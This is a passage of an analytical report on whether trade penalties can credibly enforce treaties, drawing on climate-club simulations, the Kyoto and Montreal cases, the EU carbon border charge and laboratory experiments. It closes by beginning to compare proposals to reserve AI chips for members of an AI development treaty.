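### Why harsher penalties are harder to believe

A state that saves a lot by free riding will join only if the penalty is large. Barrett warns that punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe, because they also cost more to impose. He concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good, because those cases need severe penalties.

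Suppose the tenth country saves $12 billion by free riding instead of $3 billion. Losing $9 billion of trade in CFCs and related goods will no longer persuade it to join. The members could extend the ban to other goods, worth another $400 million to each trading partner, which would raise the outsider's loss to $12.6 billion. But stopping trade in unrelated goods does not prevent leakage, so each member would lose the extra $400 million with no direct benefit.

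Irfanoglu and Sesmero (2011) treat credibility and effectiveness as separate conditions a tariff must meet. They studied whether the United States could use tariffs to make China cut greenhouse gas emissions from farming and forestry, and found that it could if the United States first joined the rest of the world in cutting its own emissions. In other cases, a tariff high enough to persuade the target may be higher than anyone would want to impose.

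One way around this is to have each treaty cover less. In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, Barrett and Kaufman recommend separate climate agreements for individual sectors, with access to trade linked to each sector's obligations. A state saves less by staying out of an agreement on one industry, so a milder penalty may be enough. Barrett points out that members who have agreed to penalties may instead take a less useful route and weaken the treaty's obligations so that they never have to punish anyone.

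### When a penalty divides the members

A penalty that benefits the members as a group can still hurt some of them, and those members may refuse to impose it. The Kyoto Protocol allowed a country that emitted less than its limit to sell permits to countries that emitted more. Under rules agreed in 2001, a country that exceeded its limit would lose the right to sell permits and have its next limit reduced.

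*The Price of Non-compliance with the Kyoto Protocol* (Hovi and Kallbekken 2004) uses a model of the world economy to estimate who would pay for this. In the model, Russia sells more than 99 per cent of the permits on the market. If Russia exceeds its limit by 3 per cent and the other countries punish it, the price of a permit for one ton of carbon rises from $9.56 to $59.41. If the other countries expected the punishment and saved permits, the price rises to $25.62. The table shows the gains and losses in millions of dollars.

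| Country | Punishment comes as a surprise | Punishment is foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | −2,467 | −2,174 |
| Japan | −4,425 | −1,483 |
| Norway | −299 | −76 |
| Canada | −276 | −181 |
| Hungary | +140 | +30 |
| Other countries with Kyoto limits | −5,915 | −2,781 |

Trade restrictions against Russia cost the countries imposing them more than four times as much as they cost Russia if they come as a surprise, and about twice as much if they are foreseen. Norway loses $299 million by punishing Russia without warning, but would lose only about $2 million if it were punished itself. It has to buy permits, and it exports oil and gas, which become harder to sell when permits are expensive. Hungary gains because it has permits to sell.

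Norway and Japan would therefore have good reason to leave Russia unpunished, but Hungary would not. In *Enforcing the Kyoto Protocol*, Hagem, Kallbekken and colleagues examined how such interests could affect votes on the committee that decided punishments. The committee later suspended several countries from trading, including Greece, Bulgaria and Ukraine, over faulty emissions records. None of them dominated the market as Russia does in the model, so these cases did not test the threat where it was least believable.

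Barrett contrasts Kyoto with the European Union's threat of tariffs over American steel. He thinks the tariffs would have harmed only the United States, though European shoppers would also have paid more for orange juice. But the European Union could choose goods that it could easily buy elsewhere, and it did not need the consent of countries that the tariffs would hurt.

### Embargoes between unequal countries

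Eichner and Pethig also tested whether the embargo threat in their model was credible, using ten countries in two groups of five, with nine already in the treaty. They count the threat as credible only if every member does at least as well by imposing the embargo as by letting the tenth country free ride.

When the groups differed only in how much climate change harmed them, the embargo never brought the tenth country in. If the harm was small and similar for everyone, the embargo even kept out a country that would have joined under free trade. Identical countries in this model have no reason to trade with one another, so cutting off the tenth country ends all trade, and the treaty does not hold together without it.

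The embargo worked better when the groups wanted different amounts of fuel. The members could then still trade with one another, and the outsider lost more by being excluded. The table shows how much more one group had to value its first unit of fuel than the other.

| Cost of extracting fuel | Embargo fails | Embargo brings in the last country | Last country joins anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Under 90% | 90% to 479% | Never |
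| Medium | Under 19% | 19% to 48% | 48% to 68% |
| High | Under 1.2% | From 1.2% | At the largest differences, up to 3.6% |

With high extraction costs and nearly identical countries, the embargo was again counterproductive.

The threat was not credible in any of the cases where the embargo would have worked, because one group of members always lost by carrying it out. The reason is probably much the same as in the permit market. If the outsider sells fuel, for example, an embargo raises the price of fuel among members, which helps those that sell it and hurts those that buy it. Payments from the winners to the losers made the threat credible in a small part of the range, but never when extraction costs were high.

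These results count more against total embargoes than against narrow bans like the one on CFCs. Eichner and Pethig's embargo covers all trade, so members give up a lot of trade that has nothing to do with leakage. Their test is also strict, since a treaty might survive even if some members lose a little.

Credibility was less of a problem in Chui Ying's student manuscript, which extends Barrett's model. According to Eichner and Pethig, its sanctions could be credible even though they did not bring every country into the treaty. Members may be willing to punish a state that the punishment would hardly affect, such as the self-supplying country in the five-country model.

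### How sanctions can make free riding safer

Some countries cooperate because they expect others to stop cooperating if they don't. *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy* (Cirone and Urpelainen, 2013) shows that trade sanctions can undermine this older form of enforcement. Sanctions make it cheaper for a country that cares about the environment to act alone, so it can no longer credibly threaten to stop when others free ride.

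Suppose such a country gains 6 from its own clean-up and pays 4 for it, but loses another 3 in business if its neighbour does not clean up too. Acting alone would leave it 1 worse off, so it would stop if the neighbour stopped. The neighbour may therefore clean up to keep the first country doing so. Now suppose the first country taxes the neighbour's goods and wins back the lost business. It then gains 2 by cleaning up alone, so it will carry on whatever the neighbour does, and the neighbour can stop and still enjoy the cleaner air.

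Members are more willing to impose a restriction that protects them from leakage, but that protection also makes them more willing to continue without the outsider. The outsider may still lose more from a complete ban than it saves by free riding, but it probably won't lose that much from a border charge. Cirone and Urpelainen likewise doubt that carbon tariffs can enforce cooperation on climate change.

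### Why the penalty has to end when a state joins

A state has no reason to join if it will face the same penalty after joining. In the five-country model with trade worth 3, the last outsider gets 22 by joining and 13 by staying out. If the others kept their tariffs after it joined, it would get 10, because it would contribute without gaining any trade.

A government may also doubt that members will keep their promise to lift the tariffs. If it thinks they will lift all the tariffs with probability p and none otherwise, it expects 10 + 12p from joining and should join only if p is above 25 per cent. If trade is worth 1 instead of 3, it expects 10 + 4p and p has to be above 75 per cent, so a state with less to gain from trade needs more confidence that the members will keep their promise.

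*Trade Sanctions and Green Trade Liberalization* analyses a rule under which the World Trade Organization (WTO) withdraws trade concessions from countries that fail to meet recognised environmental standards and gives free trade to those that meet them. If the standards are within a reasonable range, compliance is the only equilibrium, so the threat of a punitive tariff works and no country has to pay it.

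Penalties imposed for other reasons are harder to use in this way. A government that restricts trade to weaken a military rival or protect a favoured industry may want to keep the restriction even if the other state signs the treaty. Such restrictions also leave less trade for treaty members to threaten to cut off. In the five-country model, if trade was worth 1 and two of the four members had already cut off the last outsider permanently over an unrelated dispute, the outsider would get 12 by joining and 13 by staying out.

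The Montreal Protocol's promise to lift its trade bans on states that joined was easy to believe, because the bans applied only to non-parties. Members could not keep them in place against a new Party just because their own industries had come to like the protection. Parties still had to meet their obligations, however. When Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, the other Parties hinted that they would restrict its trade, and according to Barrett the hint was enough.

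### Trade law and retaliation

Members may also hesitate to carry out a threat if it would break trade law. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds all WTO members, requires them to treat one another's goods equally and generally forbids import and export bans. Article XX allows exceptions, including measures necessary to protect life or health and measures to conserve exhaustible natural resources. But these measures must not discriminate unjustifiably between countries in the same situation or serve as disguised protectionism. Under the leakage argument, a ban is easier to believe if it shelters members' industries, but this also makes it look more like protectionism.

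Barrett thought it fairly obvious that the Montreal Protocol's ban violated the rule against discrimination, though no country had complained to the WTO when he wrote in 1999. Article XX might still excuse the ban, especially because a non-party that meets the protocol's limits can keep its trade. Every state has since joined the original protocol, so no non-party remains to challenge the ban on CFCs. The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties could lead to a WTO case after 2033. Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine, which had not ratified the Kigali Amendment by November 2026, are all WTO members.

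In the closest precedent, the United States banned shrimp from countries whose boats did not protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body accepted the ban's aim but found the ban unfair, partly because the United States had negotiated seriously with some exporters and not with others. The appeals body accepted the ban in 2001, after the United States had changed the rules and made more effort to negotiate. On that reasoning, trade restrictions under a treaty open to every state should have a better chance of being accepted than a ban that one country imposes alone.

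Article XXI contains a separate exception for essential security interests. It covers trade in arms and nuclear materials, action in wartime or another emergency in international relations, and duties under the United Nations Charter to keep the peace. In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory but rejected Russia's claim that it alone could judge whether the exception applied. In 2022 other panels rejected the same defence for American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States refused to remove them, so a ruling may not stop a powerful country determined to restrict trade.

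Retaliation is often the more serious risk. A government that considers a treaty's terms unfair can restrict trade in return without waiting for a court. In *Rethinking Climate Change Governance and its Relationship to the World Trading System*, Barrett (2011) asks who should decide what each country owes and how severely to punish it. When Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council in 2007, many states without a seat were angry that a small group might take over a question that concerned them all. Barrett expects restrictions imposed by one country or a small group to provoke retaliation, and perhaps a trade war, but he thinks a new kind of climate agreement may need trade restrictions to succeed.

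A threat to cut off trade is most likely to be believed, and to bring states in, under these conditions:

- Members control the supply of the goods or the market for them, and non-parties cannot easily replace either.
- Every member needed to enforce the penalty can afford to do so, if necessary with compensation from the others.
- The penalty ends when a state joins, and returns if it does not comply.
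- Non-parties cannot retaliate strongly enough to make members give way, and the terms of joining give them little reason to try.

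## Simulations of trade penalties in the world economy

Whether a penalty is large enough to bring a state in, without harming members too much for them to impose it, depends on how much trade is at stake. The ten-country and five-country examples used invented trade figures. In a calibrated simulation, a researcher sets the parameters of an economic model so that it reproduces a real year's trade, output and emissions, then adds a treaty and recalculates what each state gains or loses. The simulated states are therefore as unequal as real ones, with some depending far more than others on trade or on selling oil.

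Researchers can't tell from data on trade and emissions how governments would behave, so their simulations assume that each government knows what joining would cost and cares only about its own country's economic welfare. This leaves out elections, lobbies and alliances. Researchers also have to decide whether outsiders retaliate, and which outcome to report if several are stable. Most of these simulations concern climate change, where economists have estimated the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide.

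### Small tariffs and a large club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, using data for 2011. Members of his club would charge their emitters at least an agreed price per ton of carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits, and put a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He tested four carbon prices with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10 per cent. In each case he assumed that the global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide equalled the agreed price.

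Without a club, each country would set a carbon price that reflected only the damage it suffers. If a ton of emissions does $25 of damage and a country bears a tenth of it, the country would charge $2.50. To join a club with a $25 price, it would have to raise its own price tenfold.

| Club's carbon price | Tariff needed | Cut in emissions if all join |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | About 2% for full membership | 9% |
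| $25 | About 2% for full membership | 18% |
| $50 | 5% for over 90% of the possible gains | 36% |
| $100 | More than 10% for full membership | 72% |

No region joined without a tariff. With a target carbon price of $100, most regions preferred to pay the tariffs. At medium tariff rates, so few joined that the world's average carbon price was lower than with a target of $50. A higher carbon price makes joining more expensive but does not increase the loss of trade from staying out.

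Nordhaus estimates what the United States would gain or lose by joining a club that already includes the other rich countries, assuming a $25 carbon price. Without tariffs, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off. Only $15.6 billion of that $52.3 billion difference comes from escaping the members' tariffs. The other $36.7 billion would come from the United States' own tariffs on the countries still outside, because such a large buyer can push down the price of its imports.

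About 70 per cent of the inducement to join depends on outsiders accepting tariffs without retaliating. Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to forbid retaliation, though Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that outsiders would obey such a rule. Without retaliation, his club hardly has a tipping point, since the United States would gain $23 billion a year from a 2 per cent tariff even as the only member.

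Nordhaus also makes it easy for regions to coordinate. His program starts with one of the 32,768 possible clubs, picks a group of regions at random and switches each one into or out of the club. It keeps the change if every region in the group gains, and continues until it finds no group that could gain by switching. In the five-country example with trade worth 3, the program would eventually pick all five countries and move them into the treaty together, even though none would join first on its own. Real governments would have to arrange this themselves, perhaps with a minimum participation clause.

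Lessmann, Marschinski and Edenhofer had reached a similar conclusion in 2009. According to Hagen and Schneider, tariffs of 1.5 to 4 per cent were enough for full cooperation in their model, which also ruled out retaliation.

### Retaliation against a small club

Hagen and Schneider kept Nordhaus's regions and tariff rates but used a more detailed trade model with several industries. They let regions outside the club retaliate with a tariff at the same rate. For every possible club, they also checked whether any single region would want to join or leave. They considered only one region moving at a time, so regions could not solve the coordination problem by moving together.

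If damage is $25 a ton, the tariff is 2 per cent and outsiders do not retaliate, the United States, Europe, China and Japan would each gain by starting a club alone. If outsiders retaliate, starting one would cost the United States about $10 billion and China about $30 billion, but each of the four would still lose by leaving a club that included everyone. In most scenarios, the smallest club that could survive with tariffs and retaliation was much larger than the club that would have been stable without tariffs.

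In the 2021 published version of their study, Hagen and Schneider conclude that trade sanctions can succeed only if both Europe and the United States belong to the club. They also warn that the tariffs can cause substantial economic losses even if they make the club grow.

American membership looks unlikely for now. Oakey (2026) reports in *U.S. Climate Withdrawal* that the president told federal agencies, in a memorandum of 7 January 2026, to move toward leaving 66 international bodies and treaties, including the UN climate convention. Other countries could not easily force the United States to join, either. According to Hagen and Schneider, Böhringer and Rutherford simulated a trade war meant to bring the United States back into the Paris Agreement and found that the threat was not credible because of American market power.

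### How much the founders matter

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, are more optimistic, even though outsiders retaliate in their model. The model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries, using data for 2014. Members choose the trade taxes on outsiders that benefit themselves most, which are roughly equivalent to a 17 per cent tariff on a typical product. The founders commit to the club first. Other countries then join in rounds if they would benefit from joining, given who is already a member. The table shows the highest carbon price at which every country ends up a member.

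| Founders | Highest carbon price | Cut in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

With full cooperation and no free riding, the carbon price would be $156 and emissions would fall by 41 per cent. If the European Union and the United States are the founders, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join, mostly because they trade heavily with one or both. China joins only in the fifth round, and Australia and India join last. Even then, India and Indonesia are close to indifferent between joining and staying out, so a slightly higher carbon price would keep them out.

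The European Union can start a club alone in this model because the model assumes that the founders are committed. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour require only that the founders end up better off than they are today. While the club was still small, the European Union would be in a tariff war with the United States, China and most of its other partners. The rounds are steps in a calculation, so the model counts no losses to the founders from this war, though a real one might last for years. The table is best read as what very determined founders could achieve.

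### Oil exporters that stay outside

*The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) looks for the carbon price, tariff and membership that would maximize world welfare. In the March 2025 version, the best club has a carbon price of about $110 a ton and a 50 per cent tariff on outsiders' goods, and Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran stay out. Columbia University's *Sustainable Development Seminar* (2025) gives figures from December: a price of $120 and a tariff of 90 per cent, with Russia, the Gulf countries and Nigeria outside. The exact tariff rate deserves little weight because it nearly doubled between the two versions, while the carbon price hardly changed.

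These tariffs are many times higher than Nordhaus's, mainly because the club requires more of its members. Bourany finds that with tariffs below 5 per cent, a large club could hold together only at a carbon price of $30 or less, which is close to Nordhaus's result. For higher prices the necessary tariff rises steeply, and for some countries no tariff is enough, because the most a country can lose is its entire gain from trade. Abandoning a worldwide carbon price of $131 would be worth close to 4 per cent of consumption to Russia and the Middle East, but only 1.5 per cent to Europe. If all other countries put a 500 per cent tariff on their goods, Europe and much of East Asia would lose more than 5 per cent, while Russia and the Middle East would lose less.

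In Nordhaus's model, even a 10 per cent tariff was too low to bring every region into a club with a $100 carbon price, and that price would have cut emissions by only 72 per cent. This is a problem for more ambitious clubs, such as the one proposed in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026), which aims for net-zero emissions and lets countries use any kind of regulation to get there, partly to comply with WTO law. For a small tariff to hold a net-zero club together, clean technology would have to become much cheaper than it was in 2011.

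In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulation, by contrast, Russia joins in the second round and Saudi Arabia in the fourth. One reason is that their club with two founders charges only $53, and Bourany also thinks Russia could be brought in at around $50. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's trade taxes also cover energy, while Bourany's club taxes outsiders' other goods but buys their oil and gas freely. Taxing Russia's manufactured goods has little effect because Russia mostly sells fuel. When Bourany adds a tariff of 30 to 40 per cent on outsiders' oil and gas, all the remaining countries join, even at $131.

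In Bourany's model, if outsiders copy a tenth of the club's tariff, the club has to lower its carbon price to below $100. But if they copy all of it, a club with a 100 per cent tariff can bring in every country at a carbon price of $131, because the trade war hurts outsiders as well. This only works for a club that is already large, so it is consistent with Hagen and Schneider's finding that retaliation does most harm at the start. The result also assumes that outsiders match the club's tariff automatically. A 100 per cent tariff would hurt the country that imposed it, so a government free to choose would probably retaliate at a lower rate and suffer less.

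### Europe's carbon border charge

No group of countries has yet tried a uniform tariff of this kind. The closest example is the European Union's carbon border charge, which has covered imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity since January 2026. Importers owe roughly what a European producer would pay for the same emissions, minus any carbon price already paid in the country of origin. A foreign government that introduces its own carbon price can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to the European Union.

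The simulations suggest that such a charge is a weak penalty. Making a dollar's worth of goods releases only about 0.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide on average, so a charge of $100 a ton amounts to a 3 per cent tariff. Bourany calculates that the charge would have to be $1,250 a ton to replace the 50 per cent tariff. If the charge had to equal the members' own carbon price, the best club could have a price of only $45 a ton, and many countries in the Middle East, South Asia and Latin America would stay out. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour estimate that carbon border taxes would achieve 3.4 per cent of the extra emissions cuts possible with full cooperation. However, their estimate assumes that governments can't escape the taxes by pricing carbon at home, which the European rule allows.

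Several of Europe's trading partners have adopted or extended carbon pricing since the European Commission proposed its carbon border charge in 2021. India set up a carbon market in 2023. In 2024 Brazil passed a law to create one, and Turkey did the same in July 2025. China extended its national market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025. Britain, which already priced carbon, agreed that year to work on linking its market with the European one, partly so that its exporters could avoid the charge.

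Turkey is the best evidence that the European Union's carbon border charge influenced governments. Turkey sends about 40 per cent of its exports to the European Union, and its officials cited the charge when they argued for a carbon market. It is also among the early joiners in both Bourany's simulations and those of Farrokhi and Lashkaripour. The evidence from China is much weaker, because the government had already listed the industries the charge covers for its carbon market by 2016. China's carbon price has also been a small fraction of Europe's, so Chinese exporters would still owe most of the charge.

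Importers will start paying the charge in 2027, when the European Union begins selling certificates for the previous year's imports, so governments have so far responded only to the prospect of it. That prospect has probably sped up carbon pricing in countries that sell a lot to Europe and were already considering carbon pricing, but it has not won over the governments most opposed to the charge. Russia filed a complaint at the WTO in May 2025. The European Union promised more flexibility in applying the charge in a joint statement with the United States that August.

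### Treaties on other subjects

The size of the founders' markets matters more than the number of founders. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulations, adding just the United States and China to the European Union raises the highest carbon price from $36 to $89. A treaty's participation clause should therefore require a minimum share of the market, as the Montreal Protocol's did, and not just a number of ratifications.

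The low tariff rates in some of these studies are a poor guide for treaties that ban exports to outsiders. In Nordhaus's example, the United States joins mostly for what it can gain by taxing outsiders' goods. A member that stops selling to outsiders gains nothing comparable and loses customers. Nearly all of a country's incentive to join would have to come from what it loses by staying out, as it does in Barrett and Dannenberg's model.

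Climate clubs can also work if a few states stay out. Bourany's club achieves about nine-tenths of the possible welfare gain without Russia and the other oil exporters. If the MIRI team is right that even one project outside an AI agreement would be dangerous, the agreement would need a penalty strong enough to bring in the most reluctant state capable of such a project, or some other way to stop that state.

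## Laboratory experiments on linking trade to cooperation

A simulation cannot show whether people would get past a tipping point, because the researcher sets the rules for how countries act. Nordhaus's program, for example, brings a group of regions into the club together whenever all of them would gain. Barrett and Dannenberg instead had 600 students at two German universities make the choices, and paid them according to their earnings in the game.

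### How the experiment worked

The students played the five-country games described earlier, in which free trade with each partner is worth either 3 or 1. They sat at computers in anonymous groups of five that stayed together for 25 rounds. In each round, every player handed in either a red card, which meant contributing to the public good, or a black one, which meant not contributing. The students saw only tables of payoffs, and the instructions never mentioned trade or public goods.

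In the unlinked game, everyone received the full gains from trade whatever they did, and a player always earned 3 more by handing in the black card. In the linked game, contributors and non-contributors put tariffs on each other. Every group began with five rounds of the unlinked game. Before each of the four remaining sets of five rounds, the group voted on which game to play.

Under the unilateral rule, a single vote imposed the linked game on all five players, who could still hand in either card. Under the multilateral rule, linkage needed as many votes as the tipping point, which was three if trade was worth 3 and four if it was worth 1. The players who had voted for linkage then had to contribute in all five rounds, while the others could choose whether to contribute. This works like a treaty with a minimum participation clause that its members cannot leave at short notice.

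Some groups played under a majority rule, which required the same number of votes but did not commit anyone to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg compare this rule to a non-binding decision by the members of the UN climate convention. Twenty groups played each version. The table gives the 2019 working paper's results after the first and last votes.

| Rule | Value of trade | Groups choosing linkage, first vote | Groups choosing linkage, last vote | Contributions in linked game, first vote | Contributions in linked game, last vote |
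|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | 3 | 80% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Majority | 3 | 35% | 85% | 97% | 97% |
| Multilateral | 3 | 50% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Unilateral | 1 | 100% | 75% | 58% | 72% |
| Majority | 1 | 25% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Multilateral | 1 | 40% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

### When one player could impose linkage

With trade worth 1, every group under the unilateral rule had at least one player who voted for linkage straight away. Players then contributed only 58 per cent of the time and earned an average of 10.8 tokens a round, less than the 11.3 they had earned in the first five rounds without linkage. Fewer than half of these groups ever coordinated successfully.

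More valuable trade made success more likely, and 15 of the 19 groups that tried linkage succeeded. But failure also reduced earnings more. If four players contribute and one does not, the players average 16.2 tokens each, less than the 17 they would each get with free trade and no contributions. After the first vote, the groups that had chosen linkage contributed more than twice as often as those that had not, yet both sets of groups earned an average of 18.9 tokens.

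Groups that failed to coordinate at the start seldom recovered. Under the unilateral rule, coordination failed in 18 cases across both values of trade. In 15 of them, the group either failed again or went back to the unlinked game.

Part of the problem was that one player who wanted linkage could impose it on four who did not. The first time a group played the linked game under this rule, players who had voted against linkage were less likely to contribute than those who had voted for it. Barrett and Dannenberg estimate the difference at 36 percentage points when trade was worth 1 and 29 points when it was worth 3.

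### When supporters had to commit themselves

Contributions under the multilateral rule were close to 100 per cent, but much of that follows from the design. With trade worth 1, at least four players had to vote for linkage and then contribute, so contributions could not fall below 80 per cent and at most one player had a choice. The share of groups that voted for linkage, which is more informative, rose from 40 per cent at the first vote to 60, 65 and finally 75 per cent.

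When trade was worth 1, players earned more under the multilateral rule than under the unilateral rule, even counting the groups that stayed unlinked. They averaged about 11.7 tokens a round after the first vote and 13.1 after the last, compared with 10.8 and 11.8 under the unilateral rule. When trade was worth 3, the difference in earnings was not statistically significant, because many groups were slow to choose linkage. The worst-performing quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule in both cases.

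In theory, nobody could lose by voting for linkage under this rule, but many players voted against it. Some may have been too optimistic about the unlinked game. Suppose trade is worth 3, and a player expects everyone who is free to choose to contribute half the time. If two others have voted for linkage, joining them is worth 17 on average, while handing in the black card in the unlinked game seems to be worth 21. But the player is wrong to expect others to keep contributing that often. In the groups still playing the unlinked game at the end, contributions were between 17 and 36 per cent.

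Consistent with this explanation, players under the multilateral rule were more likely to vote for linkage if their partners had been uncooperative in the first round. In a questionnaire after the experiment, those who had never played the linked game reported similar expectations of their partners in both games, while those who had played it expected the two games to go differently. Because they answered afterwards, experience may have shaped their expectations rather than the reverse. Still, if governments reason like these students, they may not support a binding trade penalty until they have seen voluntary cooperation fail.

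### Why a majority vote was not enough

The majority and multilateral rules both required four votes for linkage, but earnings under the majority rule were never significantly different from those under the unilateral rule. With trade worth 1, a player gains by contributing only if all four others contribute. Four votes under the multilateral rule guaranteed four contributions, so the fifth player could safely contribute too. The majority rule gave no such guarantee, because players who had voted for linkage could still choose not to contribute.

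The lack of a guarantee also made players more reluctant to choose linkage. With trade worth 1, the majority rule never produced linkage in more than 45 per cent of groups. Players in groups that chose linkage contributed 84 to 90 per cent of the time, but a single holdout reduces the other four players' earnings from 14 tokens each to 11.

The published article, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), likewise concludes that linkage needs a majority that both agrees to it and commits to it. This suggests that a joint declaration in favour of trade penalties would be much less effective than a treaty clause that binds the signatories.

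The experiment does not show how much of the success was due to the trade penalty, because every group that could make binding commitments also had the penalty. In the five-country model, three countries could gain by binding themselves to contribute even without tariffs. Testing binding commitments without the trade penalty would have separated the two effects.

### A climate club with unequal players

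Casari and Tavoni (2024), in *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, tested commitments and penalties separately. In Bologna, 315 students played 30 rounds in groups of three. Each group had a small, a medium and a large player, and each player had 12 points a round to keep or contribute. The large player's contribution gave everyone in the group 8 points, the medium player's 6 and the small player's 4. If all three contributed, each earned 18 points, compared with 12 if none did.

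In the versions with penalties, a contributor could punish any player who had not contributed, giving up 1 point for each player punished. The punished player lost 8 points if small, 5 if medium and 2 if large, to reflect the idea that trade sanctions hurt small economies most. Punished players could retaliate on the same terms. In the club version, players could also choose a treaty option, which committed them to contribute if at least one other player chose it too, and to punish anyone who contributed nothing.

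| Version | Intended contributions | Actual contributions | Points earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitments or penalties | 44% | 44% | 14.8 |
| Conditional commitments only | 50% | 41% | 14.5 |
| Penalties only | 51% | 51% | 13.6 |
| Both, chosen separately | 58% | 52% | 13.9 |
| Club | 65% | 56% | 13.7 |

The club raised intended contributions by 22 percentage points over the simplest version, but actual contributions by only 13, because some players who chose the treaty found no partner. This smaller increase was borderline statistically significant. Earnings fell by about a point a round because players lost more from punishing and being punished than they gained from the extra cooperation.

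Conditional commitments without a penalty did not increase cooperation. Casari and Tavoni estimate that more than four in five of the players who made them would have contributed anyway. Making their contributions conditional mostly protected these players from being the only contributor, and the share of rounds in which nobody contributed rose from 30 to 43 per cent. This makes it less likely that commitment alone explains the success of Barrett and Dannenberg's multilateral rule, although the two games are too different for the comparison to be conclusive.

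Players chose the treaty 593 times. In 221 cases all three players contributed, in 206 the club punished an outsider, and in the other 166 no club formed. One would expect frequent punishment if outsiders could not respond to a club in time. All three players chose simultaneously in each round, so an outsider learned of the club only when it was penalized. By contrast, in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players who had voted against linkage saw the result of the vote before deciding whether to contribute.

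The penalty was also weakest for the large player, whose contribution was worth twice as much to the group as a small player's. When the other two players formed a club, a small outsider saved 8 points by not contributing but lost 16 in penalties. A large outsider saved 4 and lost 4, so it gained nothing by joining. A small player gave up 12 points to contribute, and the three players together got only 12 back, so bringing it in added nothing to the group's total earnings.

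The small players earned less in the club version (12.8 points a round) than in the version without commitments or penalties (15.3), while the large players earned slightly more. Casari and Tavoni describe their design as a stress test of Nordhaus's proposal, which assumes that tariffs don't hurt the countries that impose them and that nobody retaliates. Their results are a reason to be cautious about clubs that start punishing non-members before they have enough members to induce the rest to join.

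### Whether people carry out costly threats

In Barrett and Dannenberg's linked game the tariffs were automatic, so the experiment could not test whether members would impose them. In Casari and Tavoni's experiment, players could choose whether to punish, except under the treaty option. About half of the contributors asked to punish those who gave nothing, and about half of the non-contributors, or somewhat more, asked to retaliate against anyone who punished them.

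Grimalda, Belianin and colleagues (2022), in *Sanctions and international interaction improve cooperation to avert climate change*, found a similar willingness among German and Russian students. Their 128 groups of six contributed to a fund that reduced the risk of a disaster in which each player would lose three-quarters of the money they had kept. In half the groups, players could also spend tokens to take money from one another. Those groups reduced the risk considerably more, while spending only 7 per cent of the money available for sanctions. When sanctions were possible, mixed groups of Germans and Russians cooperated about as well as all-German ones, which is encouraging for agreements between countries with different habits.

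Players used sanctions most in the last round, when punishment could no longer influence anyone's behaviour. People who punish out of anger or principle make a threat more credible than theory predicts, but a trade ministry may be less willing than a student to take a loss for the sake of fairness. The players also penalised individuals inside a group that nobody could leave, so the results are better evidence about compliance with a treaty than about joining one. As in the Bologna experiment, the groups with sanctions contributed more but earned less.

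Letting people choose their partners can also increase cooperation, even without penalties. In an experiment that Upadhyay (2025) co-authored, players contributed more when they could first form coalitions, because they could sort themselves by how much they cared about the worst-off player. Some of the benefit of a treaty's signing stage may likewise come from finding out which states are willing to cooperate.

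### From students to governments

Martin, Timmons and Lunn reviewed 165 sources on games of this kind in *How Well do Economic Games Model Collective Climate Action?* Researchers use these games to measure cooperation while controlling what might influence it. This control let Barrett and Dannenberg attribute the difference between the majority and multilateral rules to commitment, but it also removes much of what makes treaties difficult.

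The five players in each group were identical and knew what each outcome would pay. A government deciding whether to join a treaty has to estimate what the public good is worth and how much trade it would lose, and other governments may have good reason to misstate their own figures. The students could also vote four times, and many groups needed the practice. Governments may get only one serious attempt at a treaty, so the results of the first vote are more relevant than those of later votes. On the other hand, the students were strangers who could not talk to each other, while governments negotiate for years and might coordinate better even without a binding rule.

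The unlinked game also assumed that trade would remain free if the players did not interfere with it. The experiment therefore shows how much players lose while linkage is failing, but not whether a tariff war would continue after governments gave up on the treaty. If the war did continue, the unilateral rule would be riskier than these results suggest.

Finally, each student decided alone and kept the winnings, whereas a government may need its legislature's consent to sign a treaty, and its exporters can lobby to keep selling to non-members. An experiment could represent this by replacing each student with a team in which some members earn a private income from trade with non-members and have a say in whether the team imposes the penalty.

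## Proposals to reserve AI chips and AI services for treaty members

In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, every player had the same trade to lose. With AI chips, the states most able to build dangerous AI would often lose the least, because they make the chips themselves or control the companies that do.

Two proposals to reserve chips for treaty members come from people who want to halt work on superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* was published in September 2025 alongside the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The MIRI team's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* followed in November and shares much of its wording. Two earlier proposals would let development continue under common safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a Secure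 Chips Agreement, and *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes certifying states whose AI regulation meets an international standard.

| Proposal | Denied to outsiders | Who decides | What a member accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 treaty | AI chips and the equipment to make them | A new agency under a 15-seat council | No large-scale AI training; inspections |
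| November 2025 agreement | The same | The United States and China, by consensus | The same |
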